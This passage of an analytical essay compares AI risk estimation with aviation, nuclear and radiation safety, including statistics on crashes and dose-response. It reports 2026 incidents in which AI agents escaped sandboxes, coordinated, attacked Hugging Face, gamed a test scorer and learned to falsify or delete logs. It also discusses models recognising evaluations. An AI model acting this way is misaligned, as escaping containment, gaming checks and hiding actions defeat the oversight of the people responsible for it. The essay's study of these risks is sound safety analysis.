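Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that the FAA really relies on how earlier aircraft have performed, rather than on the calculations. If it judges that the design changes will not make things worse, it assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones.

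The method needs extensive service experience and also design stability, which means changing a design so little that the record of earlier versions still predicts how the new one will perform. Manufacturers have refined the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised to save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers put them into airliners only after air forces had used them for decades.

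To make aircraft safer, and not just predict how safe they are, the industry has to investigate its failures and correct the design. Downer calls this "recursive practice", a term from the historian Edward Constant. The corrections are often very specific, such as a change to the rivets in one kind of joint, so many of them are useless for a radically new design.

The best-known correction came from the Comet, the first jet airliner. In January 1954, one broke up over the Mediterranean with 35 people on board. Investigators could not determine the cause from the wreckage they had, so engineers modified everything they thought might have caused the crash, and flights resumed. In April, a second Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then established that the cabin was cracking from metal fatigue because stress built up at the corners of its square windows. Pressure tests had not revealed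 this. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since, but the change came only after the second crash because investigators had not known the cause of the first.

### Concorde and the reactors

The industry had little experience to draw on for Concorde, which flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed a new wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered airline service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, very few for an airliner. In July 2000 a strip of titanium on a Paris runway set off a chain of failures that ended in fire and 113 deaths, as Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* recounts.

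One fatal accident in 50,000 flights is a rate of 2 in 100,000, about 110 times IATA's figure for 2021 to 2025. The uncertainty is large because the rate is based on a single event. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one accident if the expected number in 50,000 flights were 0.025, and a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than one if it were 5.6. Dividing these expected numbers by 50,000 gives a 95% interval from about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

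Even the lower end of the interval is nearly three times the rate for airliners today. Concorde's regulators, however, had started from one severe accident per million flight hours, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight for an Atlantic crossing of three and a half hours, which is well inside the interval. Downer writes that the regulators were wrong about Concorde's safety, but one crash cannot establish that. The aircraft may have been as safe as they thought, and the crash bad luck. The details of the accident support his argument better. Concorde's engines sat in pairs inside shared housings, which the rules forbid on other airliners, and this contributed to the crash. Its Soviet counterpart, the Tupolev Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights and crashed twice in its lifetime.

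Downer thinks nuclear regulators can't use aviation's method at all. The combined record of the world's reactors is far too short to confirm the very low accident rates that regulators require, and reactors differ from one another in design far more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water, others boiling water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt each plant to the earthquakes and floods expected at its site.

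After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries argued that their own plants were too different for those accidents to be evidence against their safety. Downer points out that if one plant's accidents are irrelevant to another plant, so are its years without accidents. Some lessons do carry over, and few builders would now put all the backup generators underground, as at Fukushima. But reactor regulators have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. Estimates that Downer cites put the historical rate of serious meltdowns at between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600 reactor-years, much higher than official assessments predicted.

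In the 2024 book *Rational Accidents*, Downer made the same argument about complex technologies in general. The book explains persuasively why aviation's safety record is little evidence about the safety of reactors. But it understates innovation in airliners, since many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite airframes as radical. Aviation made that change without a wave of crashes, so a sector can evidently adopt some large innovations safely if it tries them first where people tolerate more risk.

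### When the feedback was too slow

Aviation's method can also fail when the information is available. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s. Its new MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor made it push the nose down repeatedly. In October 2018 this happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people.

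On the previous flight of the same jet, a different crew had met a similar malfunction and regained control, according to the Belfer Center's *Public Policy Recommendations from the Control Room of the Three Mile Island* (2019), by Najmedin Meshkati and Sébastien Philippe. Other airlines did not hear about this near miss in time. Meshkati and Philippe compare it with a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, when a valve stuck open and operators brought the reactor back under control. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator warned other plants, and 18 months later the same kind of fault led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

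Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond. In December it estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, published by the committee's Democratic majority in September 2020. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more. In March 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

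The committee describes the FAA's estimate as one crash every two years and treats the decision to keep flying as a gamble with public safety. But the estimate was 15 crashes over 30 years for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and accumulated only about 110 aircraft-years of service. The FAA's figures therefore imply about a 1% chance of a second crash in that time, or perhaps 2% if the FAA assumed that the fleet would grow gradually. Such a low chance helps explain the decision, but the second crash casts doubt on the estimate.

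The most likely source of the error is the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the fault, compared with the four seconds allowed by FAA guidance, and found the outcome "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes these crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and sees signs of a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. He also notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can't define exactly where one becomes the other. A long service record is reassuring only if people are honest about what has changed since. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present the MAX as a light modification,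 because airlines would then not have to train their pilots in a simulator. Its chief technical pilot told airlines that they didn't need this training.

### Do AI models stay the same long enough?

Frontier AI looks more like airliners than like reactors in volume of use, but its models do not stay in use for long. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for thirty years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024, its first "reasoning" model that September and GPT-5 in August 2025, with several smaller releases in between. Its main competitors have released models at a similar pace.

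The fast succession of models would matter less if each differed only slightly from the last. Nearly all the leading language models still use variants of the transformer, a design from 2017, and still learn first by predicting text. But the reasoning models of 2024 added extensive training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Developers then began to run models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A regulator who studied a year of conversations with a chatbot would learn very little about hundreds of agents with access to tools.

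AI developers also have less control over what stays the same when they change a system. When Boeing changes a window, its engineers know that the landing gear is the same as before. A round of training can change a model's behaviour in any area, whether or not the developer intended it, and nobody can yet list the behaviours that have stayed the same. Developers do repeat their old tests on the new model, but this again raises the problem of whether the tests resemble real use.

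Leveson similarly argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that new technology in general changes how accidents happen, so older explanations of accidents become inadequate. AI is therefore in a worse position than reactors on design stability. AI developers might still have the habit of investigating every failure and correcting its cause, and they had a chance to show it in the summer of 2026.

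### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 of them worked in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and sent each other about 70,000 messages and files. They also got onto the internet, where 688 of them, without being told to by any human, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on several of the company's servers.

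Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents they investigated found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it.

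Investigators said the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into how to exploit the test's scoring system, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Earlier accounts had said the agents were searching for the test answers. OpenAI had also mistakenly set tasks that no agent could solve honestly, about 200 according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the test but joined in anyway. They also worked out how to falsify or delete records of their actions.

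Other developers have had smaller incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* mentions a smaller case at Meta, and Newsbeast's Greek report *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* mentions one involving the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Models from separate companies were involved in similar incidents within months of each other, which is some evidence that the cause is not specific to one laboratory and that a lesson learned at one might help the others.

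OpenAI said it would restrict internet access further, isolate its sandboxes better and put more effort into monitoring the reasoning its models write down as they work. It also promised to pause activity when staff cannot quickly explain a security alert. These changes are sensible, and most deal with containment. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

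METR wants investigators to look further back for the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks they should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Until someone does this, OpenAI is in roughly the position of the Comet's engineers in early 1954, who had fixed every cause they suspected but did not know whether the real one was among them.

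The inquiry was more open than the law required, since American developers report such incidents voluntarily, but it fell well short of an air accident investigation. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI set the terms and limited the scope to a single week, though the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone noticing. The investigators did state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

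They also had to use AI to read the logs, because six days was far too short for people to read them. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The team noticed no lies from the model but was not confident that it would have caught them. Air accident investigators also have to deal with damaged recorders and missing wreckage, but aircraft do not deliberately alter the data.

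### Near misses or engineering faults?

Compared with the incidents of six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. In support of her view, the agents did several things that an AI system would have to do to escape human control permanently. They got out of a closed environment, worked together in large numbers, knowingly exceeded the limits of their task and concealed it.

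Others emphasise the mistakes that made the incident possible. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told TechCentral.ie that the most notable detail was that the impossible tasks had essentially triggered it. On this view, the agents sought a high score, as trial and error had taught them to, in an environment with weak containment and no honest way to succeed. The remedy would be to check the tasks, strengthen the containment and read the alerts. Nobody died, and none of the agents is known to have pursued a goal beyond the test.

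The second view is right about the trigger, but it doesn't show that the incident was unimportant. Nearly every near miss in aviation is also an engineering fault. The Comet crashed because of the shape of its windows, a cause as mundane as a badly designed test. A fault's importance depends on whether it could lead to something much worse, and one finding counts against the reassuring view. OpenAI said that agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one with a protein database and one with a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, told reporters that this suggests a deeper cause. Better containment of the hacking test would not remove the tendency to cheat.

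Still, Cotra's "50%" describes how the incident felt and is not a probability. To carry out a takeover that killed millions, or everyone, agents would need to defeat defenders who were actively trying to stop them, keep going after discovery, and have a motive that outlasted a test. The July incident provides little evidence on any of these requirements. The agents succeeded against people who did not know they were there. It is best to treat the incident as a precursor, a smaller failure that shares part of the causal path to a catastrophe, and to specify which part. It shows that present agents will break rules, cooperate and hide what they do for a score. How much further such agents could get is unknown.

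### When small failures predict large ones

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If such a ratio held for AI, developers could estimate the rate of serious incidents by counting minor ones, which are fairly common, and dividing by the ratio.

The ratio works only if the small and large accidents have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but they don't prevent the overfilling of a tower with flammable liquid, as happened at Texas City. Aviation has the same problem on a smaller scale. ICAO's accident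 count includes injuries in turbulence, so it would fall if every passenger wore a seat belt, but the number of crashes would hardly change.

The relation can be written as

R = N × q + R₀

where R is the rate of catastrophes, N the rate of a given kind of small failure, q the chance that such a failure grows into a catastrophe, and R₀ the rate of catastrophes that arise in some other way. Counting small failures gives N. To get R from it, one has to know q as well, and R₀ has to be small.

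Concorde shows how hard it is to estimate the rate of disasters from earlier incidents, even when the causes are plainly the same. The French investigators of the Paris crash found 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres on Concordes. In six of them, something had pierced a fuel tank, but there had been no fire. Six punctures without a fire are too few to rule out a one-in-three chance of fire at the next one, so even a careful analyst could not have calculated the rate of disasters from them. The tyre record was still a good reason to strengthen the tyres and tanks, which engineers did after the crash, before Concorde returned to service.

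For AI, all three terms are hard to estimate. N is uncertain because it is unclear what to count as one event. The 688 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared messages and plans, so they are much closer to one event than to 688 independent ones. OpenAI also took two months to notice what its agents were doing, and agents that delete records make the count too low in the cases that matter most. A developer can get a better figure by giving each new model impossible tasks under close supervision and counting how often it cheats, although a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

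R₀ is not small either. Someone who used a model to help make a pathogen could cause millions of deaths without any AI agent leaving its sandbox, so a perfect containment record would give no evidence about that risk.

The hardest term to estimate is q. For Concorde it stayed roughly constant for 24 years, because the tyres, tanks and engines changed little. For AI agents it probably rises with each generation, because the same tendency to cheat can do more harm in a model that is better at finding weaknesses and hiding what it has done. Even a developer who had recorded every incident of 2026 would still have to estimate how much harm similar incidents could cause with 2027's models.

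## From a physical measurement to a probability of harm

In radiation protection and water supply, risk can be estimated without counting accidents, because a dose-response relation converts a measured amount into a probability of disease. If AI had a comparable measurement, it would matter much less that nobody can count catastrophes or say how often a near miss becomes one. The obvious candidate is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, which developers already use to apply their capability thresholds.

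### What the instruments read

Traces of acrylamide get into drinking water from a polymer that water companies use to treat it. WHO's guideline value for acrylamide is 0.5 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory with a gas chromatograph can detect about a fifteenth of that. Two competent laboratories that test the same bottle should get nearly the same result, without having to judge how likely acrylamide is to cause cancer.

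Radiation is more complicated. Physicists start from the absorbed dose, the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray, or one joule per kilogram. They multiply it by a factor for the type of radiation (1 for gamma rays, 20 for alpha particles) and a factor for each organ, and then add up the organs. If gamma rays deliver 10 milligrays to someone's lungs and nothing to the rest of the body, the "effective dose" is

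10 mGy × 1 × 0.12 = 1.2 mSv

because the lungs have 12% of the total weight. A dose of 1.2 millisieverts spread evenly over the whole body would carry about the same risk.

The sievert therefore combines a physical measurement with weights that experts chose from what they knew about cancer. The ICRP acknowledges that using effective dose also requires an assumption about how risk varies with dose at low levels. Because the dose to a worker's internal organs cannot be measured directly, the worker's badge measures a related quantity that gives a reasonable estimate.

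A useful measurement of AI could depend on theory, but everyone would have to calculate it in the same way. Radiation scientists have had such a measurement since 1928, when an international committee agreed on the roentgen, a unit for X-rays. They have since changed the units and weights several times, as the ICRP recounts in its 2007 recommendations, but they published each new definition, so people can still relate old readings to new ones.

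### Two worked conversions

For the population as a whole, the ICRP's coefficient is about 5.5% per sievert. It covers all cancers and weights them for how often they kill and how many years of life they cost. (The 5% in common use is a rounded figure for fatal cancer.) A member of the public who receives the full limit of 1 millisievert in a year runs an added risk of

0.001 Sv × 0.055 per Sv = 0.000055

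or 5.5 in 100,000. WHO's figure for water is already a risk, but over a lifetime, so it needs only a division:

1 in 100,000 ÷ 70 years ≈ 1.4 in 10 million a year

Real doses are usually far below the limit. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) gives the dose from living within a few miles of a nuclear plant as 0.1 millirem a year, a thousandth of the limit. At the ICRP's coefficient, the added risk is 5.5 in 100 million a year. That is less than half the risk from drinking tap water that contains a single carcinogen at WHO's guideline value.

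The ICRP calls its coefficients "nominal" because they are averages over both sexes and all ages, and it warns that they do not apply to specific individuals. A child, for example, is more sensitive to radiation than a pensioner.

### How far the curve runs beyond the evidence

Most of the evidence for the coefficient comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs since 1950. None of the survivors wore a dosimeter, so researchers calculated each person's dose from where they said they had been and what had stood between them and the explosion. In *Solid Cancer Incidence in Atomic Bomb Survivors* (2007), Dale Preston and colleagues reported 17,448 first cancers among 105,427 people between 1958 and 1998. They attributed about 850 of these to the bombs, because cancer was more common among people with higher doses. The risk rose roughly linearly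 with dose up to about 2 grays.

Below about 100 milligrays, chance variation in ordinary cancers and small biases in the data increasingly hide any effect of radiation, according to an ICRP passage quoted in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The public limit is about a hundred times lower. To estimate the risk at that limit, regulators extend the straight line down to zero. This is the linear no-threshold assumption, under which every dose adds some risk in proportion to its size. The ICRP also halves the slope at low doses, because cells seem to cope better with slow damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the proper size of this correction as a matter of scientific judgement.

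More data of the same kind would hardly help. Suppose that researchers compare an exposed group with an unexposed one that is identical in every other way. About 40% of people in the United States develop cancer at some point in their lives, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). For an 80% chance of detecting an extra risk δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group has to be about

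n = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ² ≈ 3.8 ÷ δ²

| Exposure | Extra risk if the straight line is correct | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 0.55% | about 120,000 |
| 1 mSv a year for 70 years | 0.39% | about 250,000 |
| 1 mSv once | 0.0055% | about 1.2 billion |
| Water at WHO's guideline value for life | at most 0.001% | about 38 billion |

These sizes are rough because the ICRP's coefficient weights cancers by severity and the 40% figure does not. Still, the size in the last row is more than four times the number of people alive. If a million people drank such water all their lives, there would be at most ten extra cancers among about 400,000, and the total would vary by several hundred between groups of this size by chance alone. Real groups also differ in smoking and diet.

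Nuclear workers offer the most direct test at low doses, because their badges recorded their doses over many years. David Richardson and colleagues, in *Cancer Mortality after Low Dose Exposure to Ionising Radiation* (2023), combined the records of almost 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray. The increase per gray was no smaller among workers who had received less than 100 milligrays, and may have been larger. This is fairly good support for a straight-line relation between dose and risk, although the researchers could adjust for smoking only indirectly.

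Toxicologists who set limits for water often have no human data at all. In the World Health Organization's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022), the most common source is experiments on laboratory animals at high doses. The value for acrylamide comes from tumours in female rats. To get from the rats to tap water, toxicologists used a "linearised multistage model", which treats cancer as the result of several successive changes in a cell. The probability of a tumour at dose d is

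P(d) = 1 − e^−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + …)

where the q's are constants that the toxicologists fit to the tumour counts. At very low doses the terms with d² and higher powers become negligible, and the extra risk is close to q₁d, which is again a straight line. Toxicologists use the 95% upper bound on q₁, so the guideline value stands for at most one extra cancer in 100,000. If the smallest increase that a rat study can show is 5% or 10%, the model extends the result downwards by a factor of 5,000 to 10,000. It also assumes that people respond to the chemical much as rats do.

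Most other poisons have a dose below which toxicologists expect no harm. For these, WHO normally takes the highest dose that did no harm to test animals and divides it by 100. One factor of ten allows for the difference between animals and people, and the other for differences among people. WHO adds further factors if the data are poor or the effect is especially serious. The factors of ten are conventions that nobody measured for the chemical in question. But WHO publishes the factors it uses, and labels a guideline value "provisional" when all the factors multiply to 1,000 or more, so a water company can tell how well supported the value is.

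### Weinberg's eight billion mice

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named this kind of problem in his essay *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). A question is "trans-scientific" if people can state it in scientific terms but science cannot answer it. His first example was genetic damage from low doses of radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirem, close to the yearly dose that standard-setters then considered acceptable, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that testing this directly would require 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%.

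Weinberg also gave the example of a catastrophic reactor accident, whose probability could not be established by any feasible number of reactor-years of operation. He thought scientists owed the public a clear account of where their science ended. For questions beyond that point, he saw merit in open, adversarial debate, somewhat like a trial, in which people without scientific credentials could take part.

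The risk at the water guideline and the risk of an AI catastrophe are both trans-scientific by Weinberg's definition, but the AI risk is more uncertain. Radiation scientists know roughly what happens at 1,000 millisieverts and that a dose of zero adds no risk. The disputed part of the curve lies between those two points. Critics can argue that the true risk at 1 millisievert is zero or several times the official figure, but a figure a thousand times higher would be very hard to defend. AI researchers have to extrapolate in the other direction, from small observed harms to enormous ones that nobody has seen, with no known point at the far end to limit their estimates.

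### The American review of the straight line

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold assumption and to consider "determinate" radiation limits. If there were a dose below which radiation did no harm, the NRC could set its limit there and treat any lower dose as safe.

Two months later, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory set out the critics' case against the assumption. According to Reason's summary of their report, studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 100 millisieverts received slowly, and cells have robust ways to repair the damage. The researchers recommended raising the public limit from 1 millisievert a year to 5. Their cell-repair argument deserves attention, but the statistical one is weaker than it sounds. Even if the straight-line assumption is exactly right,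 a study needs about 120,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect of 100 millisieverts, so many smaller studies would find nothing significant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal, published on 15 July 2026, keeps the linear model because no alternative has enough scientific support to replace it. The proposal also rejects a safe threshold as unsupported by the evidence. According to one analysis the commission cites, any threshold is no higher than 10 millisieverts, well below the 50 that American workers may receive in a year. In 2021 the commission turned down three petitions to abandon the model from people who argued that low doses are good for health.

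The NRC proposes to drop the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American form of optimisation. Operators would instead have to take particular precautions as doses reached set levels below the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the dose limits are not changing, although operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases under the proposal. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule that drivers must go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. Texas Public Radio reports that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that companies would lose an incentive to maintain the practices that protect people.

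Public comments closed on 31 August. As of 1 September, the final rule was due on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

The NRC's position on the scientific question is strong. Even under a presidential order to look for a threshold, it did not claim to have found one. Its case against ALARA is partly about money and delay, and the dose-response curve is not enough to settle that part. If risk is proportional to dose, a dose below the limit still carries some risk, and someone has to decide how much a further reduction is worth. But both sides can state their disagreement in millisieverts, and both know how a given change in the slope would affect the estimated number of cancers.

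### What a capability score measures

Capability evaluations have no agreed unit. Many report the percentage of tasks a model completed, which is meaningful only in relation to those tasks and how the testers presented them.

ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for one OpenAI model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model each environment and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that let it use OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in working memory.

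Both scores are correct. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models because it tests them all in the same way. Someone who wanted to know what Astra could do for a determined user would need the higher score, but could not have known how much higher it was before anybody built the second harness. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do with better tools or instructions, whereas the measured amount of benzene in a water sample does not rise by half when someone finds a better way to test it.

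Once a model scores 99.9%, the test can also measure almost no further improvement. A better model will need a harder test, and nobody will be able to convert its score on the new test into a score on the old one the way people convert rems into sieverts.

METR's "time horizon" comes closer to a proper unit because it is measured in minutes or hours. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR gave three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and said the figures were not robust.

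The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It completes 40 honestly, fails 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 60% if they count it as success, and 50% if they discard those runs. The time horizon could therefore be shorter than, longer than or exactly eight hours. Each choice can be justified. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone who worries about agents that break into computers might count it as success, since finding a clever way round the rules is itself a dangerous ability.

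Radiation scientists also had to make choices, such as how much weight to give the lungs. But they made them once, through a body whose recommendations most governments follow, and applied them to everyone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technical change. They also point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on the context, the prompt, the tools it can use and the systems it works with. A standard test would have to fix all of these, so its result would apply to a setup that few people use.

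### When the model recognises the test

A further problem with capability evaluations is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This hardly arises when testing drinking water.

Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored how well each model told the two apart on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

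Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. In 2025 Anthropic examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent the thought that a situation was artificial, and the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Early in 2026 the outside evaluator Apollo Research looked at Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's published account of the model, Apollo found no flagrant misconduct but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

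This mostly affects tests of whether a model will misbehave. A model that solves a difficult virology problem has shown that it can solve it, whether or not it recognises the problem as a test. A low score is less informative because the model might have held back, yet developers rely on low scores when they release a model without extra safeguards.

Even in sectors that rely on physical measurement, a product can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. The test instruments were accurate, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring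 equipment on board. AI developers can do something similar by monitoring what models do in real use, but they would want to know about the most dangerous abilities before release. Investigators could also find Volkswagen's deception in the code because engineers had written it deliberately, whereas nobody wrote the corresponding behaviour into a language model.

### The nearest thing to a dose-response study

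Even if developers solved all these problems and agreed on a reliable capability score, they would still need to convert it into a probability of harm. For biological weapons, the first step would be to find out whether a model that does well on written tests helps people in a laboratory.

In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either leading language models or ordinary internet resources. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with the models completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the others.

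These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could hide a large effect in either direction. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The trial is therefore good evidence against the models of mid-2025 having made novices ten times as likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues would have needed more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

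Other results from the trial favour the models slightly. Participants who used them did better in four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that the models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with the models also tended to get further before they failed. The models probably helped a little but rarely made the difference between failure and success in the whole workflow.

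Written tests had suggested something much more alarming. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues asked difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's model o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Anyone who had treated that score as a dose would have expected novices with such a model to do far better than they did. Perhaps the novices didn't know what to ask, or lacked the manual skill to follow the advice. Trained biologists might have gained more from the same model, but the trial didn't include any.

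The result also goes out of date quickly. The trial measured the effect of models that were about to be replaced, on people who had little practice in using them. By early October 2026 nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. In contrast, a gray of gamma radiation does the same damage now as it did in 1945, so data from the bomb survivors remain useful 80 years later. Even an up-to-date trial could not measure deaths directly, because it would be unethical to let the experiment go that far. Toxicologists face the same restriction, but they can observe tumours in rats, whereas Hong and colleagues observed an ability, which leads to harm only if somebody chooses to misuse it. Some analysts estimate the remaining steps with risk models that take evaluation scores as inputs.

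A real dose-response relation is easier to imagine for common, milder harms. Cathy Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Minutes a day is a good measure of dose, and researchers can ask people about loneliness directly. But the participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. A trial that assigned different amounts of use could settle the question within months. This kind of work is possible in AI, at least for harms that are frequent, recoverable and ethical to study.

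### A background that moves

Americans receive an average of about 6.2 millisieverts a year from natural background radiation and medical scans, according to Reason, and neither counts towards the public dose limit. Roughly half comes from natural sources such as rocks, radon gas and cosmic rays. This natural part varies from place to place but does not depend on what a nuclear operator does. Under the straight-line model, the background also does not affect the calculation, because an extra millisievert adds the same risk to someone who already receives two as to someone who receives six.

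AI developers and researchers use a similar idea, "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone assessing an openly released model should ask how much risk it adds beyond that of existing technology, such as search engines. This is a sensible question for a developer, because a company that withholds dangerous advice prevents very little harm if a free model already gives the same advice.

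The trouble is that existing technology includes the models that came out last month. Suppose that each new release makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than it was with the models already available. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. After ten releases the attack is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as likely as before the first. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out when its models need stronger safeguards, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to establish that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The condition is important, but it requires OpenAI to know the overall risk.

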